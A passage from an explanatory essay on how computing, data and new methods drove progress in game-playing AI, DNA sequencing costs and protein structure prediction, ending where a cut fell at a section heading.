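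During a game, Ataraxos samples arrangements from the belief network. For each possible move, it plays the game forward up to 40 plies, with its own network choosing the moves for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then makes one more update of the kind used in training, but only for the current decision.

The penalties limit how strongly small differences in the search's ratings affect the choice of move. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the search rates one of two equally likely moves 0.01 higher than the other. With the values used against Niemeijer, α = 0.002 and β = 0.02, the odds of Ataraxos choosing the higher-rated move would be e^(0.01/0.022), or about 1.6 to 1, so it would play that move 61% of the time. With β set to zero, the odds would be about 148 to 1.

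| Version | Seconds per move on one H100 | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 simulations, 10 plies deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 simulations, 40 plies deep | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Same, with beliefs based on random play | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Same as the 2218 version, with β = 0 | 1.26 | 1733 |

Without the β penalty, the program played much worse with search than with no search. The search chose moves that exploited quirks in its own network's play, and other opponents did not have those quirks.

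Good search used about 300 times as much compute per move as the network alone and added 123 points. Sokota and colleagues expect this approach to reach a limit, because the search imitates only a single training update. They suggest that Obscuro's techniques might lead to a search that keeps improving with more compute.

Most of Ataraxos's strength probably came from training. Its score against Niemeijer corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If the 123 points from search carried over to games against people, the network alone would still have scored about 74%. More direct evidence comes from Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, where the network without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, although Niemeijer had been able to study its style over the first 50 games.

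### Generals.io: winning without search

A program for another game, Generals.io, got similar results with an even simpler method. Players expand armies across a map in half-second turns and try to capture the opponent's base, seeing only their own territory and the squares next to it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from wins and losses against its current self, without human games, and did not search when it played.

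The program ran on a laptop and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Part of its advantage may come from speed, since a program can act on every half-second turn without getting tired.

Much of the progress came from engineering. Better software made the new game simulator 78 times faster than the previous one on the same 64-thread processor. Moving it to a graphics processor made it another 63 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 4,900 times.

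Straka and colleagues also tested whether it helps to reward the program for reaching intermediate goals chosen by people, as in the training of an earlier program. This version led by 150 Elo points after one day of training on one processor, and by 90 after two days. The shrinking lead fits the prediction in Sutton's essay on AI research that human knowledge helps most when compute is scarce. But the researchers ended the test after two days, so it is not known whether the lead would have disappeared.

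### Diplomacy: what self-play cannot discover

Ataraxos and the Generals.io program did not need to model human behavior. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibrium strategies are equally safe, so it does not matter which one self-play finds.

This changes when players need to cooperate. Suppose two drivers get 1 point each if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. Two copies of a program that train together will settle on left or right and score perfectly either way. But if they settle on left, the program will score 0 among people who drive on the right, and more of this training will only make it more likely to keep left.

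Diplomacy has many such conventions. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. Every unit is equally strong, so a player usually needs support from other units, often a neighbor's, to drive an enemy from a province. Players can see the whole board, but they don't know what others have promised each other or whether they intend to keep those promises.

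In 2021 Noam Brown and other researchers at Facebook's AI lab trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without negotiation, using no human games. In a two-player variant, it was better than any human. In the full seven-player game, it did poorly among programs that had learned from human play, and one of those programs also did poorly among copies of DORA. Each type was competent against its own type, which suggests that they had learned different conventions.

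The lab's next program, Diplodocus, first learned to predict human moves from records of human games. It then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from those predictions. The penalty has the same mathematical form as the one in Ataraxos, but it pulls the program toward human play instead of random play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among players with more than two games.

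Cicero, a Diplomacy program from 2022, also negotiated with other players. Its language model was trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero predicted what each player would do, partly from the conversation, planned its own moves and wrote messages that fit the plan. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its developers warned that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data might fail to produce a good partner for people, even with unlimited compute and memory.

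Cooperation alone does not cause the problem. Sokota and colleagues also used Ataraxos's methods for Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. They set new records for every team size, using about 1/100 of the previous record's compute in the two-player game. But all the players were copies of one program and shared the conventions it had learned, which human partners would not have known.

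### Language models at poker and Werewolf

Language models learn from human writing before they play any game, so they start with some knowledge of how people behave. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models available in February 2026 play 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. Each pair of models played the same deals twice with the cards swapped, which reduces the effect of luck.

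OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won an average of 466 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the smaller GPT-5 mini lost 949, more than the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand. But Google's small Gemini 3 Flash won 55 per hand, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro lost 152. Pro's playing style may explain this. It voluntarily put chips into the pot in only 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2, and when an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, it often folded and lost its forced bet.

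The models ranked differently in Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion. Gemini 3 Pro came first over about 31,500 games, and Flash, which cost much less, came second. The skills that make a model persuasive in conversation evidently do not make it good at betting.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) expanded these tests to 39 models and ten games. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, each tenfold increase in cost per turn came with about 150 more Elo points. GPT-6 Luna was rated 78 at 0.13 cents per turn, and Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 424 at about 28 cents. The returns to spending look logarithmic, but the more expensive models differ in training as well as in how much compute they use. The ratings also combine poker and bargaining with chess and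 other games where nothing is hidden.

Thinking longer may help, judging by one comparison between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly equal overall ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker, by 118 to 82, and at bargaining, while using about twice as many reasoning tokens (pieces of text a model produces while working toward an answer). Claude Opus 5 won most of the board games, where it used more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. A proper test would give a single model different amounts of thinking time, as Zhang and Sandholm did with Obscuro.

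New models are improving quickly at deception games. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, which resembles Werewolf but gives players more elaborate roles. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a rating about 430 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. With that gap, Astra should win about 92% of games between the two. The result does not show how much of the difference comes from model size, training methods or thinking time.

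Training on the games themselves can make up for a large difference in model size. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion adjustable numbers, on three social games. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model with 27 billion, rose from 33% to 81%. Better instructions without training added only about 6 percentage points. On three games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%, so some of the skill carried over, but most of the gain was specific to the games it had practiced.

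## DNA sequencing: a price fall that computers did not drive

Biologists have to measure living things before they can compute anything, unlike a game-playing program, which starts with complete rules and can generate its own practice games. Measurement can get cheaper for reasons that have little to do with computers. The most dramatic example is DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical units, called bases, along a DNA molecule. There are four kinds of base, written A, C, G and T, and a human genome has about 3 billion bases in total. Reading one genome cost about $95 million in 2001, and the lowest advertised price is now $60.

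### Prices from 2001 to 2022

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked sequencing costs at the centers it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the whole series, which divides into six periods. The last column shows how far the cost would have fallen if it had halved every two years, a common reading of Moore's law.

| Period | Cost per genome | Actual fall | Fall under Moore's law |
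|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to July 2007 | $95 million to $8.9 million | 11-fold | 8-fold |
| July 2007 to April 2008 | $8.9 million to $1.35 million | 6.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| April 2008 to July 2011 | $1.35 million to $10,500 | 129-fold | 3-fold |
| July 2011 to April 2015 | $10,500 to $4,200 | 2.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
| April to July 2015 | $4,200 to $1,360 | 3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,360 to about $500 | 3-fold | 11-fold |

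At first the cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than Moore's law would predict. Then, between July 2007 and July 2011, it fell 850-fold, while the cost of computing fell perhaps fourfold. From 2011 to 2022 it fell only about 20-fold, whereas halving every two years, as Moore's law would predict, would have cut it more than 40-fold.

For most of the period, these figures are estimates rather than bills for actual genomes. NHGRI took the centers' average cost for a million bases of raw sequence, from whatever organisms they were working on. It multiplied this by 3,000, because a human genome has 3,000 million bases, and by the coverage, the average number of times the machine reads each base. Labs need to read each base several times because the pieces they read come from random places and contain errors. For July 2007 the calculation is $496 × 3,000 × 6 = $8.9 million. For July 2011 it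 is about $0.117 × 3,000 × 30 = $10,500. The cost of a raw base fell more than 4,000-fold, but the new machines read shorter pieces, so labs had to read five times as many bases per genome.

The estimates can be well below the cost of a real project. NHGRI's figure for October 2005 was $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is similar in size to the human genome and was published that year, cost about $30 million.

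The product being priced also changed. Until 2007, NHGRI assumed enough coverage to produce a rough draft of an unknown genome. From 2008, it assumed that the lab would align, or match, its data to an existing human genome, called the reference. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." The reference came from the Human Genome Project, which cost $2.7 billion, including mapping and early technology development. The 850-fold fall therefore overstates how much cheaper it became to sequence a genome that has no reference.

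Bigger budgets do not explain the fall in price. From 2007 to 2011, NHGRI's annual funding for the centers fell from about $124 million to $110 million, while their quarterly output rose about 2,900-fold.

### Reading millions of fragments at once

The break in the series comes from a change of instrument. Until October 2007, NHGRI counted only Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. It starts with many copies of one DNA fragment. An enzyme builds new strands along these copies, using ordinary bases mixed with a few altered ones that stop a strand from growing. Each altered base carries a dye whose color identifies it. This produces strands that end at every possible position. An electric field pulls them through a thin tube called a capillary, and the shortest arrive first. A laser lights up the dye at the end of each strand, and the order of the colors gives the order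 of the bases.

Each capillary reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time. According to *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution*, a 2001 sequencing machine ran 96 capillaries in parallel and produced 115,000 bases a day. At that rate, one machine would need about 430 years to cover a human genome six times.

Sequencing by synthesis reads the fragments while copying them. In the version that came to dominate, sold by the company Illumina, the steps are:

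1. Cut the DNA into short fragments and attach millions of them to a flat surface.
2. Copy each fragment where it sits, so that it becomes a spot bright enough to photograph.
3. Add dyed bases. An enzyme attaches one to each growing strand, and a chemical block stops it from attaching a second.
4. Photograph the surface. The color of each spot shows which base the strand gained.
5. Remove the dyes and blocks, and go back to step 3.

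After 100 rounds, the machine has read 100 bases from every spot. A round uses roughly the same amount of chemicals whether the surface holds a million spots or a billion, so each extra spot adds almost nothing to the cost. An earlier version, pyrosequencing, detects a flash of light when a base joins. *Data handling strategies for high throughput pyrosequencers* reports a rate of up to 10 million bases an hour, about 2,000 times that of the capillary machine, but the pieces averaged only 94 bases.

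Sanger sequencing cost $397 per million bases in October 2007. Six months later, sequencing with the new machines cost $15 per million. Computers barely improved in that time, so they cannot account for the difference. The date of the drop partly reflects when NHGRI began including the new machines in its series, which was January 2008, although they had been on sale since about 2005.

The cost of a base depends on how much a machine produces in one run:

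cost per base = cost per run / (number of reads × average read length)

Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026) gives a price of $2,400 for a four-hour run on Roche's newest machine. Roche (2026) estimates that a run yields at least 1.8 trillion bases, or about 16 genomes. That comes to $1.33 per billion bases and $150 per genome.

Most later price cuts came from reading more bases per run. Ultima Genomics attaches DNA to beads on a silicon wafer. Its latest chemistry uses smaller beads on a wafer of the same size, which allows 20 billion reads, according to Omics! Omics!'s *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026). Manufacturers also make parts last longer. Roche bases its price on a lab using each sensor chip 20 times. The sudden drop in 2015 came from sequencing centers running many of Illumina's HiSeq X machines in parallel, with largely unchanged chemistry.

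In nanopore sequencing, a DNA strand passes through a tiny hole, and the electric current through the hole changes with the bases inside it. The machine can keep reading for as long as the strand lasts, so reads can exceed 100,000 bases. Roche's method first copies the DNA into a substitute molecule fifty times longer, which Roche says gives a clearer signal. The molecules then pass through millions of pores on a chip. The semiconductor industry helped by making it possible to build such a dense sensor, rather than by lowering the price of computation.

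### What a $60 genome includes

Prices have fallen again since NHGRI's series ended. Illumina (2025) put its price at around $200 per genome in August 2025. Element Biosciences (2026) announced a $100 genome in February, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced one for $60 in October. Machines that produce long reads cost more to run. PacBio (2026) lists $345 per genome, or under $300 for customers who sequence 5,000 genomes a year.

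These are mainly list prices for reagents, the chemicals and other supplies that a run uses up. NHGRI's figures also include labor, overhead and the sequencing machines, whose cost it spreads over three years. Comparing about $500 in 2022 with $60 in 2026 therefore exaggerates the fall. Ultima Genomics' larger machine costs $1.25 million. Spread over three years, that would add about $7 per genome if a lab sequenced the 60,000 genomes a year that the company advertises. At a tenth of that volume, it would add about $70, more than the reagents cost. Human Longevity (2026) sells a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599.

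The sequencing included in the price of a genome also varies. Roche's $150 price covers reading both strands of each DNA molecule, which helps catch errors. Omics! Omics! cites a calculation that reading only one strand would cost about $30.

### What computers do in sequencing

None of these machines would be useful without computers. The first task is base calling, which turns photographs or electric currents into letters and estimates how reliable each letter is. Next, a program usually finds where each read fits on the reference genome, a step called alignment, and then looks for differences.

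If no reference genome exists, a program has to assemble the genome from overlaps between reads. At 30-fold coverage with reads of 150 bases, a human genome yields 600 million reads, which form about 180 million billion pairs. Checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take nearly six years. Many assembly programs avoid comparing every pair by cutting the reads into short overlapping words and linking each word to the one that follows it, which connects reads that share words. Shotgun sequencing, which breaks up a whole genome at random and reassembles it, depends on such algorithms as well as on fast machines.

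Computing has also become a larger share of the cost. For example, if the cost of sequencing falls from $10,000 to $100 while the cost of analysis falls only from $1,000 to $500, analysis rises from 9% to 83% of the total. *Seq*, a paper about a programming language for this kind of analysis, reports that analysis began to cost more than sequencing in 2011. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) likewise argued that falling sequencing costs make storage and analysis more important. NHGRI's series does not show this change because, according to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, it includes initial data processing but leaves out computing equipment, alignment, assembly and interpretation.

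Better software can still improve the data. PacBio uses a neural network called DeepConsensus to correct errors in its reads, and Google's AI coding agent AlphaEvolve helped make it faster and more accurate. But the 30% price cut that PacBio announced in 2026 came from a sequencing cell that labs can reuse.

### Two genomes with the same reads

Some gaps in a genome can't be closed with any amount of computing. Consider these two sequences:

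GATCATGATT

GATGATCATT

Suppose a machine makes no errors but reads only three bases at a time. The sequences GATCATGATT and GATGATCATT both produce GAT twice and ATC, TCA, CAT, ATG, TGA and ATT once each. Reading the DNA a thousand more times would only produce more copies of these reads, so an assembly program still could not determine which sequence they came from. The reads are the same because AT appears three times in each sequence, and a three-base read cannot include AT and the bases on both sides of it. The reads therefore don't show whether C or G comes between the first two copies of AT. Four-base reads would distinguish the sequences, because only the first contains CATG.

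One long repeat is not enough to cause this problem. If a stretch appears only twice, there is only one place for the DNA between the copies to go. Bresler, Bresler and Tse (2013), in *Optimal Assembly for High Throughput Shotgun Sequencing*, explain that the order becomes ambiguous when a long stretch appears three times, or when two different repeats alternate, as in X…Y…X…Y. With error-free reads of length L, reconstruction requires

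L > max(ℓ_interleaved, ℓ_triple) + 1

where ℓ_triple is the length of the longest stretch that appears three times. For a pair of alternating repeats, the length that counts is that of the shorter one, and ℓ_interleaved is the largest such length in the genome.

For human chromosome 19, they found that reads must be longer than about 2,250 bases. Below that length, no algorithm can reliably recover the chromosome, however many reads it has. Just above it, enough reads to cover the whole chromosome are sufficient. Sanger reads are about a quarter of the required length, and Illumina's reads, at 75 to 150 bases, are much shorter. The true threshold is probably higher, because the human reference genome of the time still had gaps where many of the longest repeats belong.

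The Human Genome Project partly avoided the problem by cutting the genome into large pieces and working out their order with separate experiments. About 8% of the genome was still missing or wrong. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) note that progress on the remaining gaps was limited for years, even though computers kept getting faster.

The team finished the sequence with two kinds of long read. PacBio's reads were about 20,000 bases long and had one error per thousand bases, which made them accurate enough to distinguish nearly identical repeats. Reads from Oxford Nanopore contained more errors but exceeded 100,000 bases, long enough to span many repeats completely. The team also chose a cell line with two almost identical copies of each chromosome, because in most people the copies from the two parents differ and an assembly program has to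 keep them separate.

New assembly software mattered too, although the researchers untangled many ambiguous places by hand. The resulting sequence added nearly 200 million bases and covered every chromosome except Y from end to end, but the order of the DNA remained uncertain in three places. These contain many nearly identical copies of a 45,000-base unit, and the researchers could not determine how the different versions were arranged, even from the longest reads. They grouped similar copies together and described these stretches as models.

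Complete genomes are still not routine. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a later project that assembled the genomes of 65 people, keeping the copies inherited from each parent separate. The project completed 39% of the chromosomes from end to end.

### A general law or a change of method?

Some people treat sequencing as an example of a general law of accelerating technology, in which a new method takes over whenever an old one can't be improved much further. The long-run record gives this view some support. The cost of sequencing halved every 14 months on average from 2001 to 2022, and sequencing by synthesis arrived while Sanger sequencing was improving only gradually.

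But a law should help with prediction, and this average would not have helped much. In July 2007, a forecaster who extended the trend since 2001 would have expected a genome to cost about $1.8 million four years later, but it cost $10,500. In July 2011, a forecaster who extended the trend of the previous four years would have predicted a price of $12 by 2015, but it was $1,360. Both forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of more than 100, the first too high and the second too low.

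The opposing view, that sequencing made one jump between methods and then improved at an ordinary pace, fits better, but prices kept falling unusually fast for years after the jump. The switch accounts for only a 6.6-fold fall, from July 2007 to April 2008. Machines that used the new method brought a further 129-fold fall over the next three years. Early machines probably read far fewer spots than the method allowed, so manufacturers could make large gains by fitting in more. Progress slowed as they approached the method's limit.

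Weak competition may explain part of the slowdown. Illumina's machines dominated production at NHGRI's centers, and a company without strong rivals has less reason to cut prices. Several competitors have since entered the market, yet even the lowest list price in 2026 is only about 17 times lower than the $1,000 Illumina gives for 2015. Halving every two years would have made it about 45 times lower.

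## Protein structure: simulation, data and AlphaFold

Cheap DNA sequencing has given biologists the sequences of billions of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. A gene specifies a protein as a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain then folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Sequencing does not reveal that shape, and measuring it can take months or years of laboratory work. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 different proteins had a measured structure.

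Researchers have tried two ways of calculating a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. One simulates the physics of folding, which takes an enormous amount of computing. The other learns from structures that laboratories have measured, and in 2020 it solved much of the prediction problem with a fairly modest amount of computing.

### Simulating every atom

A program cannot simply try every shape. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a medium-sized protein has 10^300 possible configurations. Real proteins fold quickly because forces between their atoms guide the chain. Molecular dynamics calculates those forces. It starts with the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, and repeats two steps:

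1. Calculate the force on each atom, using a set of formulas called a force field. The formulas cover chemical bonds, electric charges, and attraction and repulsion at short range.
2. Move each atom a tiny distance according to the classical laws of motion.

The time steps have to be shorter than the fastest vibrations in the molecule, so they last only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). *Quenching protein dynamics interferes with HIV capsid maturation*, for example, used steps of 2 femtoseconds. At that rate, simulating a millisecond takes

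10⁻³ / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps,

or 500 billion. Shaw, Dror and colleagues, in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, report that one step for a benchmark protein took 88.5 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor core. A millisecond of folding would therefore take that core about 1,400 years.

Adding processors speeds up a simulation only up to a point. Processors can share the work within a step, but each step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps must run in order.

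In 2008 D. E. Shaw Research switched on Anton, a supercomputer with 512 chips designed only for molecular dynamics. It could simulate more than 15 microseconds a day, so a simulated millisecond took about two months. The longest published simulation of this kind had covered 10 microseconds, and Anton soon completed one that covered 1,031 microseconds.

This speed came from the chips and the algorithms together. One change in how the program handled electric forces roughly doubled the time per step on an ordinary processor but cut it by about 60% on Anton.

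Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, used Anton to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. The runs covered about 8 milliseconds in total and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For eight of the proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 angstroms of the measured one. (An angstrom, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

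But the researchers chose these proteins because they are small and fold quickly. Many proteins have several hundred amino acids, and some take seconds or longer to fold. At 15 microseconds a day, simulating one second would take about 180 years. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes a later machine that is about ten times faster than its predecessor, Anton 2, but still too slow to simulate slow folding directly.

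Longer runs also do not correct errors in the physics. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* identifies force field accuracy, along with simulation length, as a main limit on these simulations. One protein that Lindorff-Larsen's team first tried was unstable in its correct shape, and they had to substitute a related protein. More computing can expose such a fault, but correcting it requires improving the force field.

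Information from outside the simulation can help more than extra speed. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* describes how researchers used a protein's sequence to give a simulation hints about which amino acids probably touch each other. The simulation could then accurately predict the shapes of some small proteins, even though the hints were only partly reliable.

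### Finding contacts in related sequences

Suppose the amino acid at position 12 of a protein has a positive charge and touches a negatively charged one at position 47. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes position 47 positive can repair the damage. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a program that compares the sequences can infer that they touch.

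Knowing enough of these contacts is sufficient to determine the protein's shape. The inference can go wrong, since related species share mutations for reasons other than contact. Two positions may also change together only because both touch a third.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold program used this evidence in 2018. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, had an entirely new design. Its lead developer, John Jumper, had earlier worked on simulation and co-authored Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues' *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (2010), one of the first studies done on Anton.

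AlphaFold 2 takes an amino acid sequence and returns the position of every atom except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. It works as follows:

1. Search databases for related sequences and line them up. If laboratories have measured similar proteins, use a few of those structures too.
2. Pass this information through a neural network that keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for pairs of amino acids. The network updates the pairs in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
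3. Place each amino acid in space as a separate rigid piece, and adjust its position and angle.
4. Feed the result back into the network and repeat.

Every two years, researchers test such programs in a competition called CASP, using proteins whose structures nobody has published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Its median score was about 92 out of 100 on CASP's main measure, GDT, which measures how many amino acids are close to their correct positions.

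Training one of AlphaFold 2's five networks took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, not counting the experiments that led to the design. DeepMind later used far more computing power than this to train DeepNash, its Stratego program. A trained AlphaFold 2 network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that started in 1971 with seven structures. Scientific journals generally require researchers to deposit new structures there. Jumper and colleagues then used computing to add to this training data. They used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and drew 75% of the final version's training examples from those predictions. This improved accuracy considerably, but it worked only because training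 on the measured structures had already made the network good.

Jumper and colleagues also ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. No single part of the network accounted for its accuracy. Two of the sequence databases include many sequences of DNA collected from soil, seawater and other environments. Removing one lowered the average score by 0.4 GDT points and removing the other by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, because each database could largely make up for the loss of the other. Scores for most proteins barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

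Using extra computing at prediction time to feed the result back into the network clearly improved accuracy. For the competition, the team also ran much of the network several times with different random selections of related sequences. They later found that dropping these extra runs made predictions eight times faster, with the same or nearly the same accuracy.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 adds little. Antibodies are a difficult case because an antibody and its target do not evolve together over many generations as two parts of one protein do. Their sequences therefore probably contain little direct evidence of where they touch, according to *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy*. *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* found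 that programs that predict the shape of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, were also more accurate with more related sequences, with large gains mainly where there were very many.

AlphaFold 2 had enough data to predict the structures of most known proteins, and by 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

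### The five systems behind the 87%

Thompson and colleagues found that compute explains 87% of the variation in protein-folding scores, and that scores rose by 6.7 GDT points with each tenfold increase in compute. They reviewed about 200 papers but could work out the compute for only five systems, including both AlphaFolds. They roughly estimated the first AlphaFold's compute as four times that of another program.

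With so few systems, one exceptional program has a large effect on the regression line. AlphaFold 2 was exceptional in both its method and its compute, and the regression attributes the effect of both to compute. The paper's stricter test, which relates changes in score to changes in compute, gives an even higher figure of 95%, but it has only four data points and the same problem.

The appendix also describes an experiment that kept the method fixed while Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, generated more candidate structures for each protein. According to the paper's text, each tenfold increase in compute improved results by 3% to 8%. But its table lists gains of 0.003 to 0.008, apparently on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. That would be 0.3 to 0.8 GDT points, about a tenth or less of the 6.7 points in the regression.

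Rosetta gained least on the hardest proteins, where its scores were in the low 30s. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would need more than 90 such increases to reach 60. Rosetta's search may have benefited unusually little from extra compute, and the experiment varied only the compute used for each prediction, not for training. Still, the experiment suggests that most of the 6.7 points came from better methods, although AlphaFold 2 could not have been trained without powerful processors.

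### Better pictures of frozen proteins

For decades, most measured protein structures came from X-ray crystallography, which requires growing a crystal of the protein. Many proteins are very hard to crystallize. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) doesn't need a crystal. Researchers freeze a thin film of water containing the protein so fast that ice crystals cannot form, then photograph it with a beam of electrons. A strong beam would destroy the molecules, so they use a weak one, which makes each picture mostly noise. Software works out which way each molecule was facing and combines many thousands of pictures into a three-dimensional map.

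Until about 2012, most cameras in electron microscopes turned the electrons into light before recording them, which blurred the picture. New detectors recorded the electrons directly, and were fast enough to capture a series of frames. The electron beam also causes blur by moving the molecules, and software could remove much of this by lining up the frames. In 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used such a detector to map TRPV1, a protein that senses heat, without a crystal. The map had a resolution of 3.4 Å, detailed enough to build a model of the protein's atoms.

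A common approximation shows why the detectors mattered so much. The number of pictures needed for a resolution of d angstroms grows in proportion to

e^(B / 2d²)

where B measures how quickly fine detail fades because of blur and other faults. The table compares two illustrative values of B.

| Improvement in resolution | Pictures needed if B = 200 Å² | Pictures needed if B = 100 Å² |
|---|---|---|
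| From 4 Å to 3 Å | 130 times as many | 11 times as many |
| From 3 Å to 2 Å | 1.1 million times as many | 1,000 times as many |

Processing more pictures also takes more computing. A laboratory with the poorer images could not realistically reach a resolution of 2 Å by buying more computers. A better detector, however, makes every picture more useful.

New software contributed at about the same time. RELION, released in 2012, used statistics to weight each part of the noisy data by its reliability and to separate molecules with different shapes. A 2016 version used graphics processors to speed up the slowest calculations by roughly ten times or more. This order of events suggests that detectors and software caused the initial jump, and that faster processors then helped many more laboratories benefit.

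### Do larger protein models keep improving?

Recent evidence indicates that larger models predict protein structures more accurately. *SimpleFold* (2025) trained one design at sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Accuracy rose with model size, training compute and the amount of data. Much of that data consisted of structures predicted by earlier models, so SimpleFold also relied on the computing and measurements that went into those predictions. *SeedFold* (2025) found that widening the main part of the network, so that it stores more numbers about each pair of amino acids, helped more than adding layers.

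*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) also reports that performance rises with training compute and concludes that the field is entering an era of scaling. But it compares different models, from AlphaFold 3 to its own model, so its trend has the same weakness as the five-system regression.

The results are quite different for predicting what a mutation does. Protein language models train on sequences alone, by predicting missing amino acids much as a text model predicts words. To judge a mutation, researchers usually calculate

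score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each. A very negative score suggests a harmful mutation. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe three families of models in which the largest versions do worse at this task.

| Model family | Better at predicting mutations | Worse |
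|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million parameters | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

Their explanation is that the largest models predict natural sequences too well. For the human protein PTEN, the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 gives the original amino acid a probability close to 1 at almost every position, so nearly every mutation looks harmful and the scores don't show which positions matter. The smallest model has the opposite problem, with scores clustered near zero. A model with 150 million parameters did best on PTEN. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The largest and smallest models were both below 0.3.

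This problem comes partly from how researchers use the models, and laboratory data can correct it. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* that larger ProGen3 models gain more from additional training on laboratory measurements. They also showed experimentally that larger models can generate working proteins from a wider range of families. The results in *ProtLingo* (2026) are another exception to the pattern, since larger conventional models generally scored best in its tests.

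Adding more natural sequences has brought uneven gains. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 models trained on yearly versions of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of mutation effects got worse between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained a billion sequences. In the best year, the average correlation with laboratory results was 0.38. Training a simple formula on a tenth of the laboratory measurements for each protein, using the language model's output, raised it to 0.52. (Some of that gain may come from seeing other mutations at the same positions.)

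For one well-studied bacterial protein, beta-lactamase, measurements from a single experiment were about as useful as a decade of growth in the sequence database. This is a strong reason to fund targeted experiments as well as larger models.

Some models have too little training data. *ProteomeLM*, which learns from all the proteins of an organism together, improved as it grew to 112 million parameters, but not when it grew to 328 million. Its developers attribute this to having only 160 million proteins in the training set. *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* estimates that an antibody model with 650 million parameters would need about 5.5 million paired sequences, which cover both of the chains that form an antibody's binding site.

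### Motion, binding and the path of folding

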